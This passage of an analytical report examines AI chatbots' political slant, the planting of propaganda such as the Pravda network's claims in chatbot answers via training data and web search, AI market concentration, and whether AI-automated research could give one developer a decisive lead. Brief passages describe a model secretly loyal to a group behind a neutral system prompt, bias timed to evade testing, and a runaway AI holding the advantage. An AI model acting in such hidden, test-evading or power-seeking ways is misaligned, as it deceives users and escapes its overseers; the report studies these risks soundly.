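where $s_i$ is the share of users who rely on company $i$ and $d_i$ is how far its slant moves them. With invented numbers, if a company with 60% of users moves them 1 point to the left and one with 40% moves them 1 point to the right, the average shift is 0.2 points to the left. If both lean left, it is a full point, however fiercely they compete. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's finding that nearly all models seem to lean the same way suggests that the second case is closer to the present one. A shared lean may come from similar training text and methods, without any company intending it.

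Users can switch chatbots, and Republicans reported modestly more interest in using models that had instructions to be neutral. This gives companies a commercial reason to remove slant, but only if users notice it. Hall has also raised the possibility of separate models for different political views. He told Harrison that people would feel less coerced but might only hear what they already believe.

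Public tests can catch some of what users miss. The survey's results are on a public dashboard, and Buyl and colleagues released their data and code. But Hall says surveys on this scale cost too much to run regularly. A model that showed political bias only in the last week before an election would also probably pass a test run in any other week.

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and the Grok instructions that xAI posts online. These rules are useful because outsiders can cite them when a company breaks its word, but they don't show whether the model follows them. According to xAI, the July failure came mainly from old instructions that an update had reactivated, so reading the published file would not have been enough to prevent it.

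Buyl and colleagues want regulators to require openness about the design choices that affect a model's politics, and to prevent any one company or small group from dominating the market. Both measures seem safer than legally requiring models to be neutral. But companies would need to disclose how they train a model as well as the instructions they give it. Otherwise, a company could publish a fair-minded system prompt for a model it had trained to favor one political side, or even to be secretly loyal to a particular person or group.

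### Planting claims in AI answers

Outsiders can influence a chatbot's answers by publishing text online. They can target the training data, hoping a future model will absorb their claims, or web search, where a new page may appear in an answer within hours. The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of around 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages and attract few human readers.

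In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources. A broader NewsGuard audit that August found that chatbots repeated false claims on news topics 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Chatbots that search the web and always answer are more useful, but they are more vulnerable to false material published online.

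Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (HKS Misinformation Review, August 2025). Of the answers they collected from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often while warning that the claims were unverified. The references mostly appeared when reliable outlets had written little on the subject. The researchers concluded that these gaps, known as data voids, explain the references better than successful manipulation of the models does.

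The two results conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard tested chatbots on claims it knew the network was pushing, and some of its questions assumed the false claim was true or asked the chatbot to write propaganda. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user encounters a planted claim. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies that want to avoid unreliable sources, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

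If data voids are the main cause, flooding the web with articles about a well-covered war should achieve little, because a chatbot has plenty of better sources. The danger is greater with obscure subjects and with new lies, which nobody has had time to check. A false story about a local candidate two days before a vote could be both obscure and new. Developers can exclude known propaganda sites, though operators can register new ones. Developers can also make the chatbot disclose when it has found only one weak source. News outlets and election offices can help by publishing accurate pages on the questions people are likely to ask.

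American campaigns now openly try to shape AI answers. The Standard describes CampSight, a service from the left-wing group Run for Something that tracks AI answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite most. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic. A candidate who publishes a clear account of her policies may make the answers more accurate, but a dishonest campaign could use the same research to decide where to plant a false claim.

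## Whether the AI market is concentrating in one company

A developer's influence on public opinion depends partly on its share of the market. The fifth of the seven claims is that one company will gain most of the market. So far a few companies share it, and the lead among them keeps changing. OpenAI and Anthropic swapped places in revenue within a year, and the most capable model is typically overtaken after about seven weeks. But chips and data centres are harder to copy than models, and few companies control their supply.

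### Forces towards concentration

Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, warn that advanced AI could become a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. The main reason is that pre-training a model costs the same however many people end up using it, while each extra customer costs little to serve. A developer's average cost per answer is

$$\text{average cost} = \frac{F}{q} + c$$

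where $F$ is the cost of training, $q$ is the number of answers it sells and $c$ is the computing cost of one more answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $10 billion and each answer costs a tenth of a cent to produce. A company that sells one trillion answers has an average cost of 1.1 cents. One that sells ten trillion has an average cost of 0.2 cents, so it can charge half a cent and make a profit while its smaller rival loses money at that price.

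Anthropic's finances show a similar pattern. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*, the company told investors in October 2026 that its gross margin was 85%, so directly serving customers cost about 15 cents of each dollar they paid. After all computing and infrastructure costs, just over 40 cents remained. Training and research presumably account for much of the difference.

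The fixed cost also keeps rising. Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), a summary of a talk Korinek gave in November 2024, estimates that effective computing power for training grows tenfold per year. Developers pay for this because models improve predictably with more computation. A company that skips this spending for a year or two may no longer be able to afford to return.

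A company can also spread the cost of training a general model over many products, since the same model can write code, translate contracts and answer questions about an election. A company that trains a model for only one of these jobs has to recover the whole cost from one group of customers.

Users' conversations may give the largest developers a further advantage. Developers can use them to find and fix a model's failures, and the better model attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a simulation in which strengthening this loop can turn a market with several competitors into a monopoly, but it doesn't establish how strong the loop is in reality. The data could be especially valuable for training persuasive models. The reward model that made small models more persuasive was trained on 56,283 conversations, and ChatGPT, with over a billion weekly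 users, has more conversations than that every minute. OpenAI would still need a way to tell which of those conversations changed anyone's mind.

Companies that already have popular products can distribute AI more easily. Google can put AI answers above its search results, Microsoft can add an assistant to its office software and Meta can add one to WhatsApp. A new company has to persuade people to download an app or visit a site, even if its model is better.

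Companies that own several parts of the AI supply chain could make the market more concentrated. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sorts business relationships in AI into layers that include capital, hardware, data centres, data, research and models. Google is active in all of them. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of the Korinek and Vipra study, warns that developers will have growing incentives to combine with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products. A combined company could then give its own model priority access to scarce chips or the best place on a phone.

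### Forces against it

Any advantage a developer gains is hard to keep secret. Rivals can study a new model, train their own models on its outputs and hire the people who built it. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Both companies are based in California, which generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. The scarcity of skilled researchers helps the companies that can pay the most, but researchers who leave take their knowledge with them.

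Korinek and Vipra's own evidence includes signs of strong competition. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, an online summary of their paper, mentions fierce price competition and a newcomer that reached the top in 17 months despite high fixed costs.

Prices have continued to fall. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, published as Anthropic prepared to go public in autumn 2026, reports Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI had dropped 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut Opus prices by 20% in September. The Chinese company Moonshot was offering an open model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

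Business customers can also switch quickly, because software that sends questions to one company's model can often send them to another's after a small change. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so many customers apparently use cheap models for routine work and pay more for difficult tasks.

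AI developers have to keep improving their models to keep their customers. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so the company could lose much of its business within a year if it stopped releasing better ones.

Some customers may be becoming less likely to switch developers, though. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), a report on Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, says that more than 11,900 customers paid the company at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than half of them used both its models and one or more of its own applications, compared with around 30% at the end of 2025. A tool that a whole department uses takes longer to replace than a model, which is easy to replace.

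Well-funded competitors also make a monopoly less likely. Google and Meta can fund AI with advertising revenue, and Musk's SpaceX raised a record sum from investors in June. In October, Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says is on par with ChatGPT and Claude at coding and answering legal and financial questions.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, they square each company's percentage share of sales and add up the results:

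$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of sales and adding the results. A market with one seller scores $100^2 = 10{,}000$, and one with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so one company with 40% of sales adds 1,600 points, while four companies with 10% each add 400 in total. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

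OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's filing gives $16.96 billion for the same three months. If these two companies were the whole market, Anthropic would have 62.9% and OpenAI 37.1%, and the index would be

$$62.9^2 + 37.1^2 \approx 5{,}330$$

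This score is extremely high mostly because the calculation leaves out Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI business, the Chinese developers and everyone else. A market with only two companies can't score below 5,000. Google's AI revenue is hard to add because much of it comes through search, advertising and cloud services that also sell other things.

The table compares several possible markets. The 2025 row is a rough estimate, calculated backwards from reports that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had nearly tripled in a year and Anthropic's had grown about twelvefold.

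| Market | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal companies | 10% each | 1,000 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic with six others (invented) | Anthropic 44%, OpenAI 26%, others 5% each | 2,760 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic alone, third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic 63%, OpenAI 37% | 5,330 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic alone, third quarter of 2025 | OpenAI about 70%, Anthropic about 30% | 5,800 |
| One dominant company and one rival (invented) | 90% and 10% | 8,200 |

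The index doesn't show which company is larger, and it barely changed between 2025 and 2026 even though the smaller company overtook the larger one. That reversal matters more than the index for assessing whether one developer could become dominant, because it shows how quickly a company with more than twice its rival's revenue can fall behind.

The companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic counts the whole sale, including the part the cloud company keeps, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through the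 two clouds. If that share still held and the clouds kept a quarter of each sale, an invented figure, Anthropic's quarterly revenue would fall to about $15 billion and the index to about 5,200, but Anthropic would still be ahead.

Annualised figures, which scale a recent month's or quarter's sales up to a full year, are less reliable. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. OpenAI told investors the same month that the figure was about $50 billion, and four times its third-quarter revenue is $40 billion. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that annual recurring revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November, almost 20% below the company's target.

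Revenue is also a poor measure of influence over public opinion. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that use Claude for programming rather than for questions about politics. OpenAI earned less in the third quarter but had 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. A better measure of the risk from slanted answers would be how many people ask each model about politics, and how many of them ask only one model.

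### Who has the best model

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines each AI model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 first place had changed hands 17 times. The median time in first place was about seven weeks. Among the leaders after GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 held first place longest, for just over three months.

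Those stays are measured for each model, so a company's lead may last longer than seven weeks. When a developer overtakes its own earlier model, the count may rise without any rival gaining ground. Still, no developer has repeated GPT-4's year at the top with a single model.

The leading models have similar scores. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, according to Epoch AI. Astra did best on mathematics but did not lead on software engineering, which many companies pay for. OpenAI had the highest-scoring model that month, but its annualised revenue did not rise between then and the end of November.

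Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. An earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so there is no sign that the gap is closing. The lag is longer on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

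Public tests may make open models look better than they are, because developers can prepare for tests whose questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, a four-month lag on public tests would really be closer to eight months. The analysis also notes that testers often rent open models from outside companies that may run them badly, which could make the models look worse than they are.

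Many customers may accept a lag of eight months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. The lag would matter even less to someone running fake accounts, who can already get most of the persuasive effect from a small open-weight model. A company with a monopoly on the best models therefore wouldn't be the only one able to use AI for persuasion.

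These comparisons leave out models that developers keep for themselves. A self-reinforcing research lead would probably appear first in those models, and outsiders might not see it until the company released one.

### How a close race fits with a concentrated market

The AI market could become concentrated in a few companies even if the technical gap between them is small. This has happened with large passenger jets. Airbus and Boeing compete hard for orders and their planes are similar in quality, but hardly anyone else can afford to develop one.

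Suppose that all developers together earn $G$ a year after paying the direct cost of serving customers, and each has to spend $F$ a year to keep up with the best models. The number of companies that can survive without outside money is at most

$$N = \frac{G}{F}$$

With invented values of $200 billion for $G$ and $40 billion for $F$, five companies can keep competing. If $F$ rises to $100 billion and $G$ stays the same, only two can. Those two might overtake each other every seven weeks while the others drop out.

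Falling prices help customers and show that no company can yet charge what it likes, but they can also lead to concentration. If they reduce $G$, fewer companies can pay for the next round of training. Prices can fall without this effect if people use AI much more as it gets cheaper. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told investors that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending as long as use kept growing at its current pace.

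Investors can keep a company competing long after its sales stop covering its costs. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, but the company says it has over $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate, the money would last about three years. If the market shrinks to one or two companies, the survivors may simply be those whose investors were willing to fund losses the longest.

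A market with only two AI companies left would protect public opinion only if their models leaned in different directions. If both leaned the same way, people who disliked that could switch only to open models.

### Chips and clouds

A competitor can match a leading model within months, but building a data centre takes longer and requires chips and electricity that others also want. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence* calls Nvidia a near-monopoly supplier of computing power. Nvidia designs the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest features on them. Each of these stages has fewer serious competitors than the development of leading models does.

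Scarce computing capacity is expensive, as Anthropic's accounts show. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the company's return to a loss to the $5 billion it spent on short-term computing that quarter. It had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, total about $895 billion. A newcomer without such contracts might have to wait for capacity, even if it had a clever idea.

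Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity from companies that compete with it. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI business, SpaceXAI, among the suppliers. Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic and sell its models through their cloud services.

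In principle, a supplier could raise Anthropic's prices, delay its chips or favour its own model. This is less dangerous because Anthropic has several suppliers and can move some of its work between them. The suppliers also depend on Anthropic, since they have built data centres on the promise of its payments. The danger would be greater for a small developer with only one cloud contract.

Nvidia's position may also weaken. Google develops its own AI chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million of Nvidia's H100 chips. TPUs give developers an alternative to Nvidia, but they also strengthen Google, which already has a leading model, a search engine and YouTube.

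China's open-weight developers may find it hardest to get enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, although comparing two sites does not measure China's total supply. Chinese companies make several of the strongest open models, so a lasting chip shortage in China could also weaken the competition that keeps prices down in America.

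Nvidia's control of chips lets it influence who gets to train the next model, and over several years that may decide whose answers people read. But it doesn't let Nvidia control what an existing chatbot says, so Nvidia can't make Claude argue for a candidate.

### What competition authorities have done

Between 2024 and early 2025, authorities in Britain, the European Union and the United States examined the main partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. None of these reviews ended with an order to undo a partnership.

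| Authority | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff | Treated it as a merger and cleared it (September 2024) |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Amazon's investment in Anthropic | Too small for a UK merger review (September 2024) |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Google's partnership with Anthropic | No merger, because Google had not gained material influence (November 2024) |
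| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | No merger, because Microsoft had influence but not control (March 2025) |
| European Commission | Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | No merger review, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control (2024) |
| European Commission | Microsoft and Inflection | Dropped after an EU court ruling limited its powers (September 2024) |
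| US Federal Trade Commission | Microsoft with OpenAI; Amazon and Google with Anthropic | Staff report, no enforcement (January 2025) |

Merger law applies when one company gains control of another or, in Britain, at least material influence over it. A cloud company can be a developer's investor, supplier and reseller without reaching that threshold. For example, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's founders will hold 50.1% of the general vote and that strategic business partners hold most of a class of non-voting shares. This limits how far Amazon and Google can direct Anthropic, but it doesn't reduce Anthropic's need for their data centres.

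Federal Trade Commission staff described in a report how AI developers depend on the cloud companies that invest in them. Developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services, and some contracts gave the cloud company access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and for other companies to get computing power, but the report set no rules.

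Regulators have had more success against a straightforward purchase. In December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's acquisition of Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. British and EU authorities also had objections, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months after the lawsuit.

Courts and regulators have also acted on distribution. In September 2025 an American judge, who had already ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. That December the European Commission opened a case about Meta's plan to keep rival AI assistants off WhatsApp's service for businesses. Both cases concern whether people can reach a competing chatbot through products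 they already use, which matters more for public opinion than which companies hold minority stakes in others.

The Federal Trade Commission's large AI inquiry in autumn 2026 is mainly about consumer protection rather than market concentration. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that the agency sent 50-page demands for records to Anthropic and OpenAI. It asked about security failures, privacy, safeguards and marketing, and a company could answer all of these questions satisfactorily while still dominating the market.

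A more basic limit of competition law is that, in the United States, a company can legally gain a monopoly by making a better product. The law forbids gaining or keeping one through exclusionary conduct, such as contracts that lock out competitors. If a developer won most users because its model was best, American authorities would have little to object to until it abused its position. Korinek and Vipra argue that competition policy is about more than prices, since concentration in a very powerful technology could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. But most competition cases depend on harm to customers or competitors, and a model's slanted answer about an election doesn't fit well into either category.

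The same laws could hinder attempts to make AI development safer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, finds that Anthropic won't slow its research alone and wants the whole industry to act together. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking cartel law, so they would probably need a government's permission or a law requiring them to do so. Such an agreement might also help the leading companies stay ahead, because newcomers would have to slow down before they had caught up.

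## Whether AI that does AI research could give one developer a lasting lead

The developer with the best model now usually loses first place within weeks. That could change if AI takes over the research that improves AI, because one company's systems might then improve so quickly that rivals a few months behind could not catch up. A company that far ahead could become powerful with few customers and without persuading anyone. By autumn 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of the research at leading developers. But the most careful public calculation suggests that AI progress does not yet keep itself accelerating, and even a very large lead might last only a few months.

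### Bostrom's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines. He thought this would lead to an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid, self-reinforcing progress as AI does the research that improves AI. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, turned this into an argument about power in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

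Bostrom begins with the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. He expresses its speed as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, the effort grows only as fast as a company can hire. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the AI supplies most of the effort, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises as quickly.

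If one project's takeoff lasts days or weeks, it will probably end before any rival's begins. That project would then have a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to stop its rivals from ever catching up. Bostrom thinks this might happen even if the takeoff is slower, since a few months as the only project with superintelligence could be enough. If the company lost control of its AI, the AI itself might hold the advantage.

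The argument that AI research done by AI could make one developer dominant depends on several assumptions. AI must be able to do nearly all the research, and good ideas must not run out too quickly. Rivals must start too late to catch up and be unable to copy or steal what the leader has. Superior intelligence must also give its owner power over the people who control armies and factories. Large technical leads have not always brought such power. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for about four years after 1945, and it did not gain control of the world.

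### A model of self-improving research

Whether good ideas run out too quickly is partly an economic question. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) explain it with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers.

Suppose the next doubling takes six papers. Two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it is over in a month and a half. When each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, the total time for any number of doublings stays below

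$$\frac{2}{1 - 0.75} = 8 \text{ months}$$

In reality, some physical limit would stop this before the eighth month. Which of the two cases applies depends on whether the required work more than doubles or less than doubles each time.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. With $A$ for the quality of AI software, its growth rate is

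$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = k \, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

- $A$ covers algorithms, data and training methods. It doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful research.
- $R$ is research effort.
- $\lambda$ measures how well effort adds up when many researchers work at once. At the median value of 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress $2^{0.6} \approx 1.5$ times as fast.
- $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of $A$ divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$ if effort stays the same.
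- $k$ is a constant that sets the scale.

If AI does the research, $R$ rises with $A$. In the simplest case, $R$ is proportional to $A$, so the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda - \beta}$. Progress then accelerates if $\lambda > \beta$, or equivalently if $\lambda/\beta > 1$.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden assume that a company has a fixed supply of these, and give AI labour a weight of $\alpha$ in research effort. The condition becomes

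$$r = \frac{\lambda \alpha}{\beta} > 1$$

The ratio $r$ is the number of times software doubles each time total research effort doubles. With their median values of 0.6 for $\lambda$, 0.5 for $\alpha$ and 1.2 for $r$, $\beta$ is 0.25.

Economists can estimate $r$ by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of researchers grew. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) did this for five fields in *Estimating Idea Production*.

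| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (SAT) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |

Chess has the best data of the five fields and is the only one with a central estimate below 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn that a poor measure of research effort undermines everything calculated from it. The five fields also don't include language models.

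Davidson and Houlden start with the figure of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it five times to fit an AI company whose research is fully automated. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after pre-training. Then they lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would be fixed, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines on which to make easy discoveries, and to 1.2 because ideas will probably be harder to find by 2030.

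Each adjustment is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. Leaving out only the adjustment for improvements after pre-training gives about 0.8, which reverses the conclusion. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a self-reinforcing acceleration at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI fully automates the research, the supply of chips stays fixed and no human decision slows progress.

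At the median values, the acceleration is mild. Each doubling takes $2^{0.25 - 0.3} \approx 0.97$ times as long as the last, and $r$ falls as software approaches its limits. Most of the speed comes from a jump at the start, when a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this would make software progress about 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. They give about a 60% chance that a year would then bring more than three years' worth of progress, and about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten years' worth.

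### What acceleration does to a lead

Faster progress makes a given delay more costly. If some measure of AI doubles every $T$ months and a rival is $m$ months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

$$\text{gap} = 2^{m/T}$$

A rival four months behind, roughly the lag of the best open-weight models, trails by a factor of 2 on a measure that doubles every four months. If the measure doubles every month, the rival trails by a factor of 16.

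The gap widens because the leader reaches the fast phase first. Suppose each company's level doubles every four months until it automates its research, and every month after that. The table sets the leader's level at automation to 1.

| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 16 |

The rival is never more than four months behind. If it could rent the leader's AI researchers from the first day, both would speed up and the gap would stay at 2. A company that wanted to widen its lead would therefore have a reason to keep its best research systems to itself.

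These numbers are illustrative, and they don't measure power. Having 16 times the software efficiency does not mean having 16 times the influence over voters or the military strength. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that ten times as much computation in pre-training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasive effect. If software improvements worked the same way, a factor of 16 would add only about 1.9 points.

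When two companies have equal numbers of chips and fully automated research, the ratio $r$ also affects whether the gap between them grows or shrinks. If $r$ is below 1, the leader's progress slows as it advances, and the rival gains on it. If $r$ is above 1, the gap widens as long as the acceleration continues. In Eth and Davidson's faster example, the leader would have 128 AI researchers after seven months, while an identical company four months behind would have 2.

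But the leader must slow down as it approaches the limits of what its chips can do. Davidson and Houlden guess these limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first systems that automate AI research. The rival would reach the same limits about four months later, and the lead would disappear. To keep its lead, the leader would have to use its months ahead to hold the rival back or to gain something the rival can't copy, such as most of the world's chips.

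Revenue could help a developer keep its lead. A company with a better model can earn more, buy more chips and use them to train an even better one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop in one of its models and notes that it already operates inside AI companies. However, the loop takes much longer than a software improvement because it requires building data centres.

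### Chips, experiments and training time

Even a million AI systems doing research would have to test their ideas, and testing takes chips. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into the final training of models. Most of the rest went into experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed, adding more AI researchers means each can run fewer experiments.

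Eth and Davidson think there are ways around this. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also remove mistakes from experiments before running them.

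This reply is weaker if the best algorithms help only in very large training runs, because a company with a fixed number of chips might then be unable to use them fully. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small. They add that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their supply of chips was growing, and might find different ones if it weren't. The one attempt they report to measure how well labour can replace chips was inconclusive.

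Training takes time as well. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before an improvement makes further research more productive. This delay limits how much a company can do with a short lead. If it needs three months to train and deploy each generation of AI researchers, a four-month lead gives it time for only one new generation.

A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten its training runs. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, the company could finish any number of runs within 20 months. At 75%, the limit is eight months. They conclude that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. However, a year's delay may give a rival enough time to catch up.

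Progress may also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up, so that overall efficiency $A$ depends on the efficiency of both:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose each of the two processes starts with an efficiency of 1 and AI can improve only the second. Overall efficiency starts at 0.5 and can never rise above 1, however much AI improves the second process. From outside, the start of this limited spurt could look like the start of explosive growth.

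### Theft, imitation and governments

A thief who copied the leader's model and training methods would erase a software lead in a day, but would still need chips to use them. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a rival with the same software and a fifth of the leader's computing power improves about 38% as fast ($0.2^{0.6}$), because progress rises less than proportionally with computing power. A single theft would therefore not keep the rival level with the leader, but repeated thefts might. Eth and Davidson want companies to be able to withstand state hackers before letting AI-driven progress exceed an agreed speed.

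Imitation is slower, and the leader has some control over it. Rivals can train on a model's outputs only if people outside the company can use the model. Keeping it private costs the leader revenue, which it may need for chips, and doesn't stop employees from taking ideas with them when they leave. If most of the employees were AI systems, though, fewer people would know the important ideas, so rivals would learn less from those who left.

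A government could end a private lead by taking over the company, forcing it to share its technology or ordering it to stop. It could also strengthen the lead by guarding the company's secrets and denying chips to foreign rivals. Local politics already slows data-centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. This opposition does more harm to developers that still need to build data centres than to those that already have capacity.

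### Why some expect a large lead and others expect diffusion

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, used historical analogies to argue that one developer could gain a large lead even if AI doesn't jump to superintelligence overnight. Progress can be continuous and still be so fast that a short delay leaves a rival with outdated technology. He called this, at best, one argument among many.

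Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, makes a stronger claim in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to a summary in Aalborg University course material, he argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage comparable to that of nuclear weapons. He illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which better technology helped the American-led coalition defeat a large Iraqi army with few losses. If AI compressed decades of research into a few years, a small lead in time could produce a similar mismatch. But weapons must be built and deployed as well as designed, and the coalition had years to do that.

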